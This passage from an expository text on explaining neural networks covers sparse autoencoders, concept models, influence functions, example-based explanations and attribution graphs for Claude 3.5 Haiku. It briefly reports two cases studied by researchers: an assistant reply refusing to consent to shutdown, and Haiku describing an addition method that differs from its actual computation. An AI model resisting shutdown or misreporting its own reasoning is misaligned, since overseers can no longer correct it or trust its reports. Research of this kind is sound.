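The visible scores can themselves contain more information than the concepts do. When Saralajew and colleagues let each score depend on only a 33-by-33-pixel patch of the photograph, the species accuracy that the scores could support fell from 72% to 43%, close to what the annotations support. Much of the information had therefore come from outside the patch that should show the concept. Even these local scores often relied on the wrong part of the photograph. With one label set per species, the strongest evidence lay near the correct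 body part for 80% of head concepts but 18% of body concepts, because a bird's head identifies its species and the species determines every other label. With labels for each photograph, the figures were 59% and 46%.

Leakage isn't always a fault. If the list of concepts is too short for the task, the model may need some extra information to be useful. But someone who gives "curved beak" as the reason for a decision needs to know whether the score came from the beak.

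### Concepts that nobody chose

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) reverses the order: an algorithm finds candidate concepts in the activations, and people name them afterwards. It is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of a finished one. Its encoder turns the activations *a* into a longer list *z* with few non-zero entries, and its decoder tries to rebuild *a* from that list:

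$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b)\big), \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert a - W_{\text{dec}}\,z \rVert^2$$

TopK keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The term *b* is a learned constant. Other versions replace TopK with a loss penalty that grows with the total size of the entries. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space that serves as an internal feature, and the matching entry of *z* is that feature's strength.

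The pentagon, with five features stored in two numbers, shows why this can undo superposition. When one feature is present alone, its neighbours also give false readings, but these are weaker than the true one. With *k* = 1, the encoder therefore keeps only the true reading, and the decoder rebuilds the activations exactly. If two neighbouring features are present together, the encoder has to drop one, and about 35% of the squared length of the activations is lost as *reconstruction error*.

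An explanation should include the decoder's reconstruction error. Suppose a network's logit is 4.0 but falls to 3.4 when the decoder's output replaces the real activations. The features then account for 3.4, and the list of their contributions should include the unexplained 0.6.

To label a feature, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate it most and writes a phrase that fits them. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) shows how good this kind of guess can look. The small language model GPT-2 was given sentences to complete, such as "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is the name that appears once. Munigety trained an SAE with 1,024 features on one layer's activations, and it captured 99.8% of their variance. For each of 16 names, at least one feature was strongly active (30 to 52 on average) when that name was the answer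 and weakly active (0 to 7) when it was the repeated name. "Mary is the answer" seems a perfect label for the feature that follows this pattern for Mary.

Removing a feature lowered the right name's lead over the wrong one by an average of 0.67 logits on sentences where the feature's name was the answer, and had almost no effect on others. The usual lead was about 3.7, so the features contributed to the answer but weren't needed for it. Even with 15 of them removed, the model was right 98% of the time, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because a feature that affects only its own name leaves most of the test sentences unchanged. A more informative result is that the 15 features together accounted for only 31% of the variance, so describing the layer as representing the answer's name would leave out most of what it contains.

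Researchers still disagree about how useful SAEs are. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that SAEs find different features when they start from different random settings. It also cites a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, in which random baselines matched fully trained SAEs at predicting concepts and at editing a model's behaviour. An SAE also has less to untangle if most neurons already have one main role, as Tigges and colleagues found in a Qwen model. The best evidence in favour of SAEs comes from image classifiers.

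### From features to a phrase

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, CVPR 2026) uses an SAE to explain single decisions in words. Its method, TEXTER, applies Integrated Gradients to internal features instead of pixels and keeps the six that contributed most to the predicted class. It then generates a *concept image*, a synthetic picture that activates those six features as strongly as possible while still resembling a natural image. A linear map carries the classifier's response to this image into the space of CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common space. TEXTER compares the mapped response with about 130 candidate phrases and returns the closest.

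For a photograph of a cat among cushions, TEXTER returned "whisker spots" as the explanation for "cat", whereas an earlier method that translates the whole image returned "cushions".

To test the concept images, Yamauchi and colleagues fed them back to the classifier and counted how often it gave its original answer:

| Classifier | Six neurons, no SAE | Six SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| ViT (transformer) | 11% | 99% |
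| DINO ViT-S/8 (transformer) | 8% | 89% |
| ResNet-18 (convolutional) | 92% | 80% |
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 92% | 83% |
| DINO ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 79% | 48% |

For the transformers, six SAE features are enough to reproduce the answer, but six neurons are not. For the convolutional networks, SAE features do worse than neurons, in one case much worse. Whether an SAE helps therefore depends on the network, and an explainer can run this test before choosing between the two.

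The evidence for the phrases is weaker. On ResNet-50, CLIP's score for how well phrase and picture match was 0.227 for TEXTER, 0.207 for the earlier method and 0.205 for phrases picked at random. This comparison favours TEXTER because the pictures were its own concept images, and it chooses phrases for their closeness to those images. TEXTER is also limited to a list of candidate phrases. A language model writes 100 of them from the class name alone, so they tend to be what a person would expect, and a second model adds 30 based on the photograph. If a classifier labels a photograph "wolf" because of snow and neither model mentions snow, TEXTER can't identify snow as the reason and will return a plausible phrase about wolves instead.

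### A language model with concepts built in

Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs applied the bottleneck idea to text with Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. No suitable list of concepts existed, so they had a language model tag 44 million passages, then clustered, filtered and merged about 14 million distinct tags into a library of 33,732 concepts. A second model then used the library to label the training text.

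Steerling-8B fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64, and can do so in any order within a block. This helps with input attribution too: a masked token is something the model met constantly in training, so it makes a more natural baseline than a grey patch does for an image classifier. Just before the output, a concept module splits the model's internal state into named concepts, unnamed concepts and a remainder ε. The last step is linear, so the logit for any token *y* splits in the same way:

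$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Here $k_i$ is the strength of named concept *i*, $K_i$ is its direction and $W_y$ contains the output weights for *y*. The second sum does the same for the unnamed concepts, which are three times as numerous. In the final version, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active for each token. Training adds three penalties to the usual objective: one for wrong named concepts, one for whatever the named part misses and the unnamed part fails to reconstruct, and one for overlap between the two parts.

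Suppose the token "goal" gets a logit of 4.5, made up of 2.0 from "football", 0.9 from "match reports", 1.2 from unnamed concepts and 0.4 from the remainder. These are exact shares, so setting "football" to zero in the module lowers the logit by exactly 2.0. Madsen and colleagues measure how much of the output passes through concepts, both named and unnamed, which here is 4.1 out of 4.5, or 91%. For Steerling-8B the figure is 87.6%. In the example, the concepts a person could read, "football" and "match reports", supply only 2.9 of the 4.5, or 64%.

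The equation explains how concepts become a token, but not how the many layers below produced those concepts. A concept's label can also be incomplete, even when its share of the output is exact. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its effect on the output would be measured correctly but attributed to sports alone.

How much performance the design costs is hard to determine, because the models in the comparison differ in data and had 2 to 16 times as much computation for training:

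| Model | Base version, average of 7 benchmarks | Instruction-tuned version, average of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

Madsen and colleagues call the base model competitive, and it scores about 11% below the average of its peers, which also include Gemma 1 7B at 60.4. The instruction-tuned version, which is closer to what people use, is about 26% below. Their smaller models, trained with and without the concept module, are a fairer test of the design. They found that the module had a small, fixed effect on how performance improves with computation, not a penalty that grows with size.

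### Finding the faults in a concept explanation

A missing concept is the hardest fault to notice in TCAV because the scores don't sum to a total. A score of 0.83 for stripes doesn't show whether grassland matters more. To check, the explainer can test grassland as a second concept, or cover the background and run the network again. With methods that have a total, the explainer can measure how much the concepts miss. For a bottleneck, this is the accuracy lost when a new classifier gets only the concept scores. For an SAE, it is the change in the output when the reconstruction replaces the real activations. For Steerling-8B, it is the unnamed part plus the remainder.

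Correlated concepts require better counterexamples. Photographs of striped things may differ from random photographs in other ways, for instance by showing more animals, and the fitted direction will include those differences. Kim and colleagues suggest fitting "striped" against dotted and meshed textures instead, so that the direction includes less besides stripes. They also check a direction by sorting unrelated pictures by how well they match it. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a direction for "CEO", pinstripes came first, so the direction probably included suits or ties. In a bottleneck model, the explainer can blur the body part that a concept refers to. When Saralajew and colleagues did this to the concept embedding model, the concept's score fell by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than when they blurred a random area. The predicted species still changed in 19%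 of cases, so a user could not have learned from the scores what changed the decision.

The explainer should test a label by using it to predict when the feature will be active on new inputs, including near misses, because the examples that inspired the label will always fit it. Munigety's features looked like a complete set of name detectors until they were tested on sentences containing eight new names. None of the ten most selective features was the strongest for any of these names, and three features that the first analysis had passed over were the strongest instead. Madsen and colleagues showed people the words most typical of a concept in their library and asked them to rate possible labels without knowing where each came from. On a scale from 1 to 5, the library's labels averaged 3.98, labels written by other people 3.50, and labels of similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or less. These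 ratings show that the library's labels suit the text, but not whether they suit the model's own variables. For that, a language model rated how well each label matched the tokens that its concept promotes, and the average was 3.77 out of 5.

A concept can be present in the activations without affecting the decision. A linear classifier that detects it perfectly shows only that the information is there, so the explainer has to change the concept's activation and see whether the output changes. Strong or selective activation is no substitute for this test. Among Munigety's ten most selective features, the more sharply a feature distinguished between a name's two roles, the less effect removing it tended to have (a correlation of −0.56). When Munigety reworded the sentences, the features stayed almost as active, but the average effect of removing one fell from 0.89 logits to 0.42. Steerling-8B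 had a similar problem after its first round of training. For about a third of the concepts, adding the concept's direction to the internal state never activated the concept at any strength, so the team had to train the model to respond.

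## Explaining a decision through examples

Instead of naming a concept such as "stripes", an explainer can show other cases and let the reader compare them with the one in question. Explainers use four kinds of example, which answer different questions:

| What the reader sees | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| A similar case, or *nearest neighbour* | Which known cases does the network represent most like this one? |
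| A *prototype* built into the model | Which stored example did the model compare this input with to reach its decision? |
| An influential training example | How would the output differ if training had gone ahead without this example? |
| A counterfactual input | What change to this input would have changed the decision? |

People can easily mistake a similar case for a cause of the network's decision. For example, the old loan file that most resembles a refused application may have had no effect on the network, perhaps because it was never in the training data.

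### Similar cases and prototypes

To find a nearest neighbour, the explainer runs a collection of stored cases through the network, records one layer's activations for each, and picks the case whose activations are closest to those of the input. Closeness in activation space can differ greatly from closeness on paper. Here is the refused applicant from the loan network beside two earlier cases:

| | Debt | Income | Job | Address | Account | Savings | Neuron A | Neuron B | Decision |
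|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Refused |
| Case 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Refused |
| Case 2 | 0.72 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.6 | Approved |

Case 1 is the nearest neighbour because its activations are identical to the applicant's, although all six entries on the form are different. Someone comparing the forms would choose case 2, which differs only in having a slightly smaller debt, but got the loan. Case 1 better shows how the network represents the applicant, but the applicant would have trouble seeing any resemblance.

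A nearest neighbour is something the explainer looks up after the decision. ProtoPNet, an image classifier that a group including Rudin introduced in 2018, makes the comparison part of the decision. Each class has several prototypes, and each prototype is the list of activations for a small patch of a training photograph. For a new photograph, the network finds the patch that best matches each prototype, converts the squared distance *d*² between their activations into a similarity, and adds up the weighted similarities to get the class's logit:

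$$s_j = \log\frac{d_j^2 + 1}{d_j^2 + \epsilon}, \qquad \text{logit} = \sum_j w_j s_j$$

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose "crow" has two prototypes, a beak and a wing, both with weight 1, and the squared distances are 0.25 and 1. The similarities are then about 1.61 and 0.69, and the logit is 2.30. "This beak looks like that beak" therefore describes a real step in the calculation, whose contribution to the logit is known. The word "beak" is less certain, because the match, like the concept scores in the bird models, may partly reflect other parts of the photograph.

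### Inputs that would change the decision

One decision can have several counterfactual examples, as the refused loan did. Explainers usually look for the one closest to the original:

$$\min_{x'}\; d(x, x') \quad \text{such that the decision for } x' \text{ differs from the decision for } x$$

The result depends on how the explainer measures the distance *d*. If *d* is the sum of the changes to the six inputs, the closest approved version of the refused applicant has a debt just under 0.733 and is otherwise the same. If *d* is the straight-line distance, the closest version changes every input a little, with a debt of 0.757, an income of 0.329 and 0.307 for each of the other four. If a change in income counts half as much as the same change in debt, perhaps because this applicant can more easily earn more, the closest version has an income just over 0.4 and is otherwise the same. All three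 statements about the network are true, but the first and third are more useful as explanations because a person can remember and act on them.

The smallest change to an image that alters the network's answer is often a pattern of pixel changes too faint to see. It reveals a weakness in the network but doesn't explain the decision to a viewer. Explanation methods therefore have to restrict the search to realistic images. If they do this with an image generator, the counterfactual also depends on what the generator can produce.

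### The effect of a training example

The direct way to measure how a training example affected a decision is to remove the example and retrain the network. This would take a separate training run for each example, so researchers estimate the effect with an *influence function*, a tool from statistics that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard derivation.

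Training looks for the parameters θ* that minimise *J*(θ), the average loss over *N* examples. Now give one example *z* a small extra weight ε. The slope is zero at a minimum, so the new best parameters θ(ε) satisfy

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\,\nabla L(z, \theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating this with respect to ε and then setting ε to zero gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} + \nabla L(z, \theta^*) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

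*H* is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of *J*, which measures how sharply the loss curves. To get the effect on some output *f*, such as the loss on a test case, multiply by the slope of *f*. Removing *z* means setting ε to −1/*N*, so the predicted change is

$$\Delta f \approx \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta^*)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z, \theta^*)$$

A model with one parameter, θ, illustrates this method. It is fitted to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss ½(*z* − θ)². The best θ is the mean, 4, and *H* is 1. The test case is 5, so the test loss is 0.5 and its slope is −1. The slope of the loss for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6. Removing 10 should therefore raise the test loss by ¼ × (−1) × (−6) = 1.5.

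Retraining on 1, 2 and 3 gives a mean of 2 and a test loss of 4.5, so the real rise is 4.0. The formula misses 2.5 of this, for two reasons:

- It doesn't move θ far enough. The formula takes θ from 4 to 2.5 instead of 2, because it uses the curvature of the full dataset. Removing 10 also removes a quarter of the curvature, so the other three numbers pull θ further than predicted. The test loss is 3.125 at 2.5 and 4.5 at 2, which accounts for 1.375 of the gap.
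- It treats the test loss as a straight line with a slope of −1, but the loss gets steeper as θ moves away from 5. Moving θ to 2.5 really raises the loss by 2.625, not 1.5, which accounts for the other 1.125.

Both errors shrink when the example is a smaller part of the data. With a thousand copies of each number, the predicted rise from removing a single 10 is 0.0015, and the actual rise is 0.0015015. Removing a large group of examples at once brings the errors back.

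The derivation also assumes that training has reached a single best setting, but a deep network usually has many equally good settings, and engineers usually stop training before it reaches any of them. Grosse and colleagues therefore use a different interpretation, taken from 2022 work by Bae and others. Under this interpretation, the score estimates what would happen if someone adjusted the finished network to fit one example slightly better or worse while keeping its parameters and other outputs close to what they were. This is a narrower question than what the network would have become without the example.

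### Influence in language models

For a network with a billion parameters, the Hessian has a billion rows and columns, far too many to invert. EK-FAC, the method Grosse and colleagues used, treats layers separately and builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices. TRAK, another common method, uses random projection to compress each example's gradient into a short list of numbers, then does the calculation with those.

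Before 2023, no one had applied influence functions to a model with more than 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied them to language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. In one test, they looked for the training passages that most influenced a reply in which an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, these passages shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its subject. For the largest, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a crew has to leave behind a ship's computer called Hal. The influence scores were also surprisingly sensitive to word order. A passage had almost no influence if the phrase related to the answer came before the phrase related to the question.

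No passage came close to explaining a reply alone. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole reply by *e*, or about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and no passage scored above 1 for any of the eight replies whose score distributions Grosse and colleagues plotted. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages had between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the reply. That is a high concentration, but the scans covered millions of passages, so the top 1% still includes tens of thousands. Showing someone only the top three passages has the same problem as telling them about three features out of 303.

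A retraining experiment also suggests that a model can learn one fact from many parts of its training data. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with and without the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one part, unless that name was very common. Among facts with at least ten such sentences in the data, accuracy fell only from 18.8% to 15.1% for one collection of texts and from 20.5% to 17.3% for Wikipedia. The small drop suggests that the models had also learned from indirect evidence, although some mentions may have survived the filter under other names.

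### Accuracy and cost since 2025

Grosse and colleagues could not check their scores by retraining because the models were too large. For smaller models, *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) calculates influence exactly. It applies the chain rule backwards through every training step, so it doesn't need a Hessian or a perfect minimum. It also fixes every random choice in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the data, so the result applies to one particular model.

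Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% portions of the training data, retrained, and compared the actual losses with the predicted ones. For an image classifier, the rank correlation was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions were less accurate when they removed more data, as the example with four numbers would suggest. The method also works only if the trained model changes smoothly when the data's weights change slightly, and many standard training procedures need adjusting for this to hold.

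Explaining one prediction this way takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower for a single prediction on the image task, but they share most of their computation across predictions, so they become faster when someone wants to explain thousands.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to reduce the cost by measuring combinations of predictions in each backward run and estimating the individual influences from the results. For 500 predictions, the correlations with retraining after removing 1% of the data were:

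| Backward runs | Language model (92 million parameters) | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 500 (exact method) | 0.995 | 0.91 |

So a tenth of the runs gives less than half of the accuracy. The language model result also covers only a final stage of training on 2,048 examples. For the full training of a leading model, even one extra run per explanation would cost far too much. Estimates that need less computation exist for larger models, and *dattri-LLM* (2026) describes software that computes them for models up to OLMo-3-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. Users can again get more accurate scores by running the computation for longer.

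Approximate methods have particular trouble when many documents contain the same information. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents the model had learned each one from. When each fact appeared in one document, TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. When each fact appeared in 50 differently worded documents, TRAK found fewer than 10% of them. EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. BM25, an ordinary keyword search, did well throughout, helped by the unusual words in the invented facts.

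Part of the problem was how the methods scored a document. They averaged over all its tokens, although only a few stated the fact. The usual loss made this worse because it multiplies each token's gradient by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. Once the model has learned a fact and predicts the key word with 99% confidence, that word keeps only 1% of its weight in the score. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens, which raised the share of correct documents by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods.

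They then tested the new loss on real facts by deleting the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retraining. Factual accuracy fell by 8% when they used the usual loss to choose the documents, and by 40% when they used the new one. Low scores in earlier studies may therefore partly reflect a poor choice of loss rather than a lack of influential documents.

### The mushroom experiment

A group of computer scientists and psychologists in Austria used mushroom picking to study whether examples help people make better decisions. They chose this task because mistakes can be deadly and many edible species have poisonous lookalikes. They trained an image classifier on several thousand photographs, made sure it was sometimes wrong, and built it into a fictitious phone app that listed likely species with the probability and edibility of each. Participants decided whether each mushroom was edible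 and whether they would pick it.

*Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* describes two earlier studies by the same group. In the first, an online study of 410 people, participants who saw a nearest neighbour for each likely species and a Grad-CAM heat map made more correct decisions than those who saw only the predictions. A general lesson on how the AI worked had no significant effect. The group repeated the comparison in an artificial forest at an arts festival, and among the 328 visitors with usable data, those who saw the explanations again made better decisions. Many visitors said they had mostly looked at the neighbours, but the design could not show which of the two explanations had helped.

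*Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking* (Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024, ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems) reports an experiment comparing three kinds of explanation. The 501 participants were divided into four groups. One saw no explanation, one saw nearest neighbours, one saw Grad-CAM heat maps, and one saw concepts. The concepts were the network's most important units for the prediction, each shown with a label and an activation map. Nearest neighbours improved decisions the most overall.

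The effect varied from mushroom to mushroom. Before the experiment, the researchers sorted the explanations into reassuring ones, which seemed to fit the prediction, and concerning ones, such as a heat map that highlighted only the background. Explanations seemed to help most when they were reassuring and the AI was right, or concerning and the AI was wrong. An explanation that fits a wrong prediction may persuade someone to pick a poisonous mushroom.

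The experiment is good evidence that neighbours are useful for this task, but weaker evidence that they help people understand the network. A person can use a photograph of the predicted species like a field guide, comparing it with the mushroom and noticing that the stem is wrong. To separate the two effects, another group would have to see photographs of the predicted species chosen without the network's activations. The result also comes from one classifier and one visual task, so it doesn't show that neighbours would beat heat maps for loans or X-rays.

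### Working out the reason

In all these uses, the reader has to work out which shared property matters. If the app shows two pale mushrooms in grass, the network may have matched the caps, the gills or the grass. People will probably assume it matched whatever they would have looked at themselves.

Sindlinger and colleagues found the same gap in influence scores when they checked what influential sentences contained. They used only cases where retraining had shown that the model needed sentences with a particular property. For grammatical patterns, the share of the ten top-ranked sentences with that property was at best 86% for phrases like "there are few cars" but only 30% for words like "himself". For facts, it was at most 35%.

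Many of the other sentences were relevant in less obvious ways. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, can help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of its two parts, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Someone who sees a sentence about Paris at the top of the list can't tell whether it taught the model that Paris is the capital of France or only made "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about capitals.

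A contrasting example narrows the possibilities. Sindlinger and colleagues also ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on an incorrect version, which removes much of what the two versions have in common, just as a foil does. For some patterns, including "himself", they found the relevant sentences only by making this comparison. With nearest neighbours, the explainer can show the closest case that got the same decision and the closest that got the other one. The refused applicant would then see case 2 beside case 1 and could tell from the single difference that a slightly smaller debt was enough for approval.

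If no such pair exists, the explainer can make one by changing the suspected property and running the network again. If replacing the grass with bare soil changes the predicted species, the grass mattered. The explainer should try more than one kind of soil, though, in case the network is responding to the new background instead.

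## Tracing a decision through the network's internal features

Replacing the grass in a photograph can show that the grass mattered to the network, but not how the network used it. Researchers follow a decision step by step by tracing how internal features activate one another between the input and the output. The best-known method, published by researchers at Anthropic, produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of internal features and their estimated causal effects on one another for a single input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024.

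### Building a readable substitute

A language model has attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which contain the neurons and process the information at each position. The researchers first train a *transcoder*, which receives the same input as an MLP layer and learns to predict its output using a long list of features, few of them active at once. The transcoder thus approximates the layer's computation, unlike a sparse autoencoder, which only reconstructs activations.

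Ameisen and colleagues used a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one:

$$\mathbf{a}^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,\mathbf{x}^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

Here $\mathbf{x}^{\ell}$ is the model's internal state at layer ℓ, $\mathbf{a}^{\ell}$ lists the feature activations, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. Training penalises both wrong predictions and active features. The largest transcoders had these properties:

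| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Features active per token, on average | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

A *replacement model* is the original model with the transcoder's predictions in place of its MLP outputs. For the research model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on about 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest tokens. Even so, a replacement that differs from the original about half the time is a poor guide to the original's answers.

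The researchers therefore build a *local replacement model* for each prompt. They add *error nodes*, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to predict, and fix the attention patterns (which positions each attention layer draws information from) at their values in the original model. The local model's output then matches the original's exactly. The construction guarantees this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

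### From edges to a diagram

Fixing the attention patterns and a few scaling factors makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The edge from a source *s* to a target *t* is the source's activation times a weight:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The edges into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and its graph contains a single feature, "Texas". With invented numbers, the edges might be:

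| Target | From the word "Dallas" | From the Texas feature | From error nodes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas feature | 3 | – | 1 | 4 |
| Austin logit | 1 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 1 | 4 |

To rank the nodes, the method ignores the signs of the edges and divides each edge by the total for its target. "Dallas" then supplies ¾ of the input to Texas and ¼ of the input to Austin, and Texas supplies ½ of the input to Austin. The influence of "Dallas" on the answer is the sum over both paths:

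$$\tfrac14 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac34 = 0.625$$

The remaining 0.375 comes from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues call the share that leads back to the prompt the *replacement score*. It was 0.61 in a graph that they present as representative, made with the research model's largest transcoder, so almost 40% of the influence on the output came from error nodes, which nobody can interpret. The same graph had a *completeness score* of 0.80, a more lenient measure that gives partial credit for steps whose inputs are mostly features.

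Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The default pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, stricter pruning had this effect, with the removed nodes counted as errors:

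| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

People turn these numbers into a story by naming the features, merging similar ones into groups called *supernodes*, and choosing which groups to draw. In another acronym prompt, the researchers merged three features that responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce this manual work, but a person or a program still has to decide which differences to ignore.

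Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the output their final diagrams account for. The diagrams omit features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as one that detects a prompt about mathematics. A completeness score of 0.70 for the pruned graph therefore doesn't apply to the few boxes in the final diagram.

### Testing the diagram on the original model

Because the graph describes a substitute for the original model, the researchers treat it as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the original. They change the activations of a supernode, hold the MLP outputs at the resulting values up to a chosen layer, and let the later layers run normally, except that attention patterns stay fixed.

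Some of these tests are nearly certain to succeed. If the graph has an edge from A to B and another from B to C, suppressing A will almost certainly lower B, because the same fixed weights produce both the edge and the effect. The effect on C and on the final answer is more informative.

Across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. Part of that agreement is built in for the same reason. The researchers also compared the local replacement model with the original directly. A change to one feature had similar effects in both models one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers, so a long chain of features needs more testing than a single link.

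### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

When Haiku completes "36+59=", its attribution graph has two main pathways. In one, features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". In the other, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Together they select 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

The feature for "6 plus 9" resembles an entry in a memorised addition table, and there is a mathematical reason for such an intermediate step. A feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Write *g* for what the first number contributes and *h* for what the second contributes. Then, for any such feature,

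$$[g(1)+h(4)] + [g(2)+h(3)] = [g(1)+h(3)] + [g(2)+h(4)]$$

If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one bracket on the right must be positive too. The feature will therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. No feature can detect "the sum is 5" in one step from the separate numbers, but a later feature can do so by combining entries from the table.

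Lindsey and colleagues found the same "6 plus 9" feature active in text with no explicit arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995, because the volume number plus 1959 gives the year. Replacing the feature with the one for "9 plus 9" changed the prediction to 1998.

In the original sum, suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last column. Suppressing those for the final 9 gave 91, although 6 plus 6 would suggest 92, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. The 98 doesn't rule out ordinary column addition, since 9 + 9 = 18 also carries a 1. Suppressing the last-digit features left the "near 92" features mostly intact, and suppressing the approximate features didn't affect the last-digit pathway, which is better evidence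 that the pathways are separate.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The researchers computed a new graph for the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before. The reply describes a correct method for adding 36 and 59, but apparently not the one that produced 95. They attribute the mismatch to training, in which the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, while the circuits that do the addition develop separately.

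A model's account of how it reached an answer can be fluent, relevant and mathematically correct without being faithful to its computation. This single case doesn't show how often that happens, or whether models describe other kinds of decisions more accurately. It is also weak evidence that the model has no mechanism for carrying digits, because the attribution graph has error nodes and covers only one sum.

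The graph's description of the calculation may also be partly an artefact. A joint review by Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and other researchers from five organisations cites evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Transcoders preserve information but not necessarily geometry, so they may break one smooth calculation into many separate lookup-table entries. Neither description involves carrying the 1, so the conclusion about Haiku's self-report is more secure than the details of the two pathways.

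### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Haiku also completes the real Dallas prompt with "Austin". In its graph, Dallas features activate Texas features, and these combine with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". This suggests a two-step story in which the model identified the state, then its capital.

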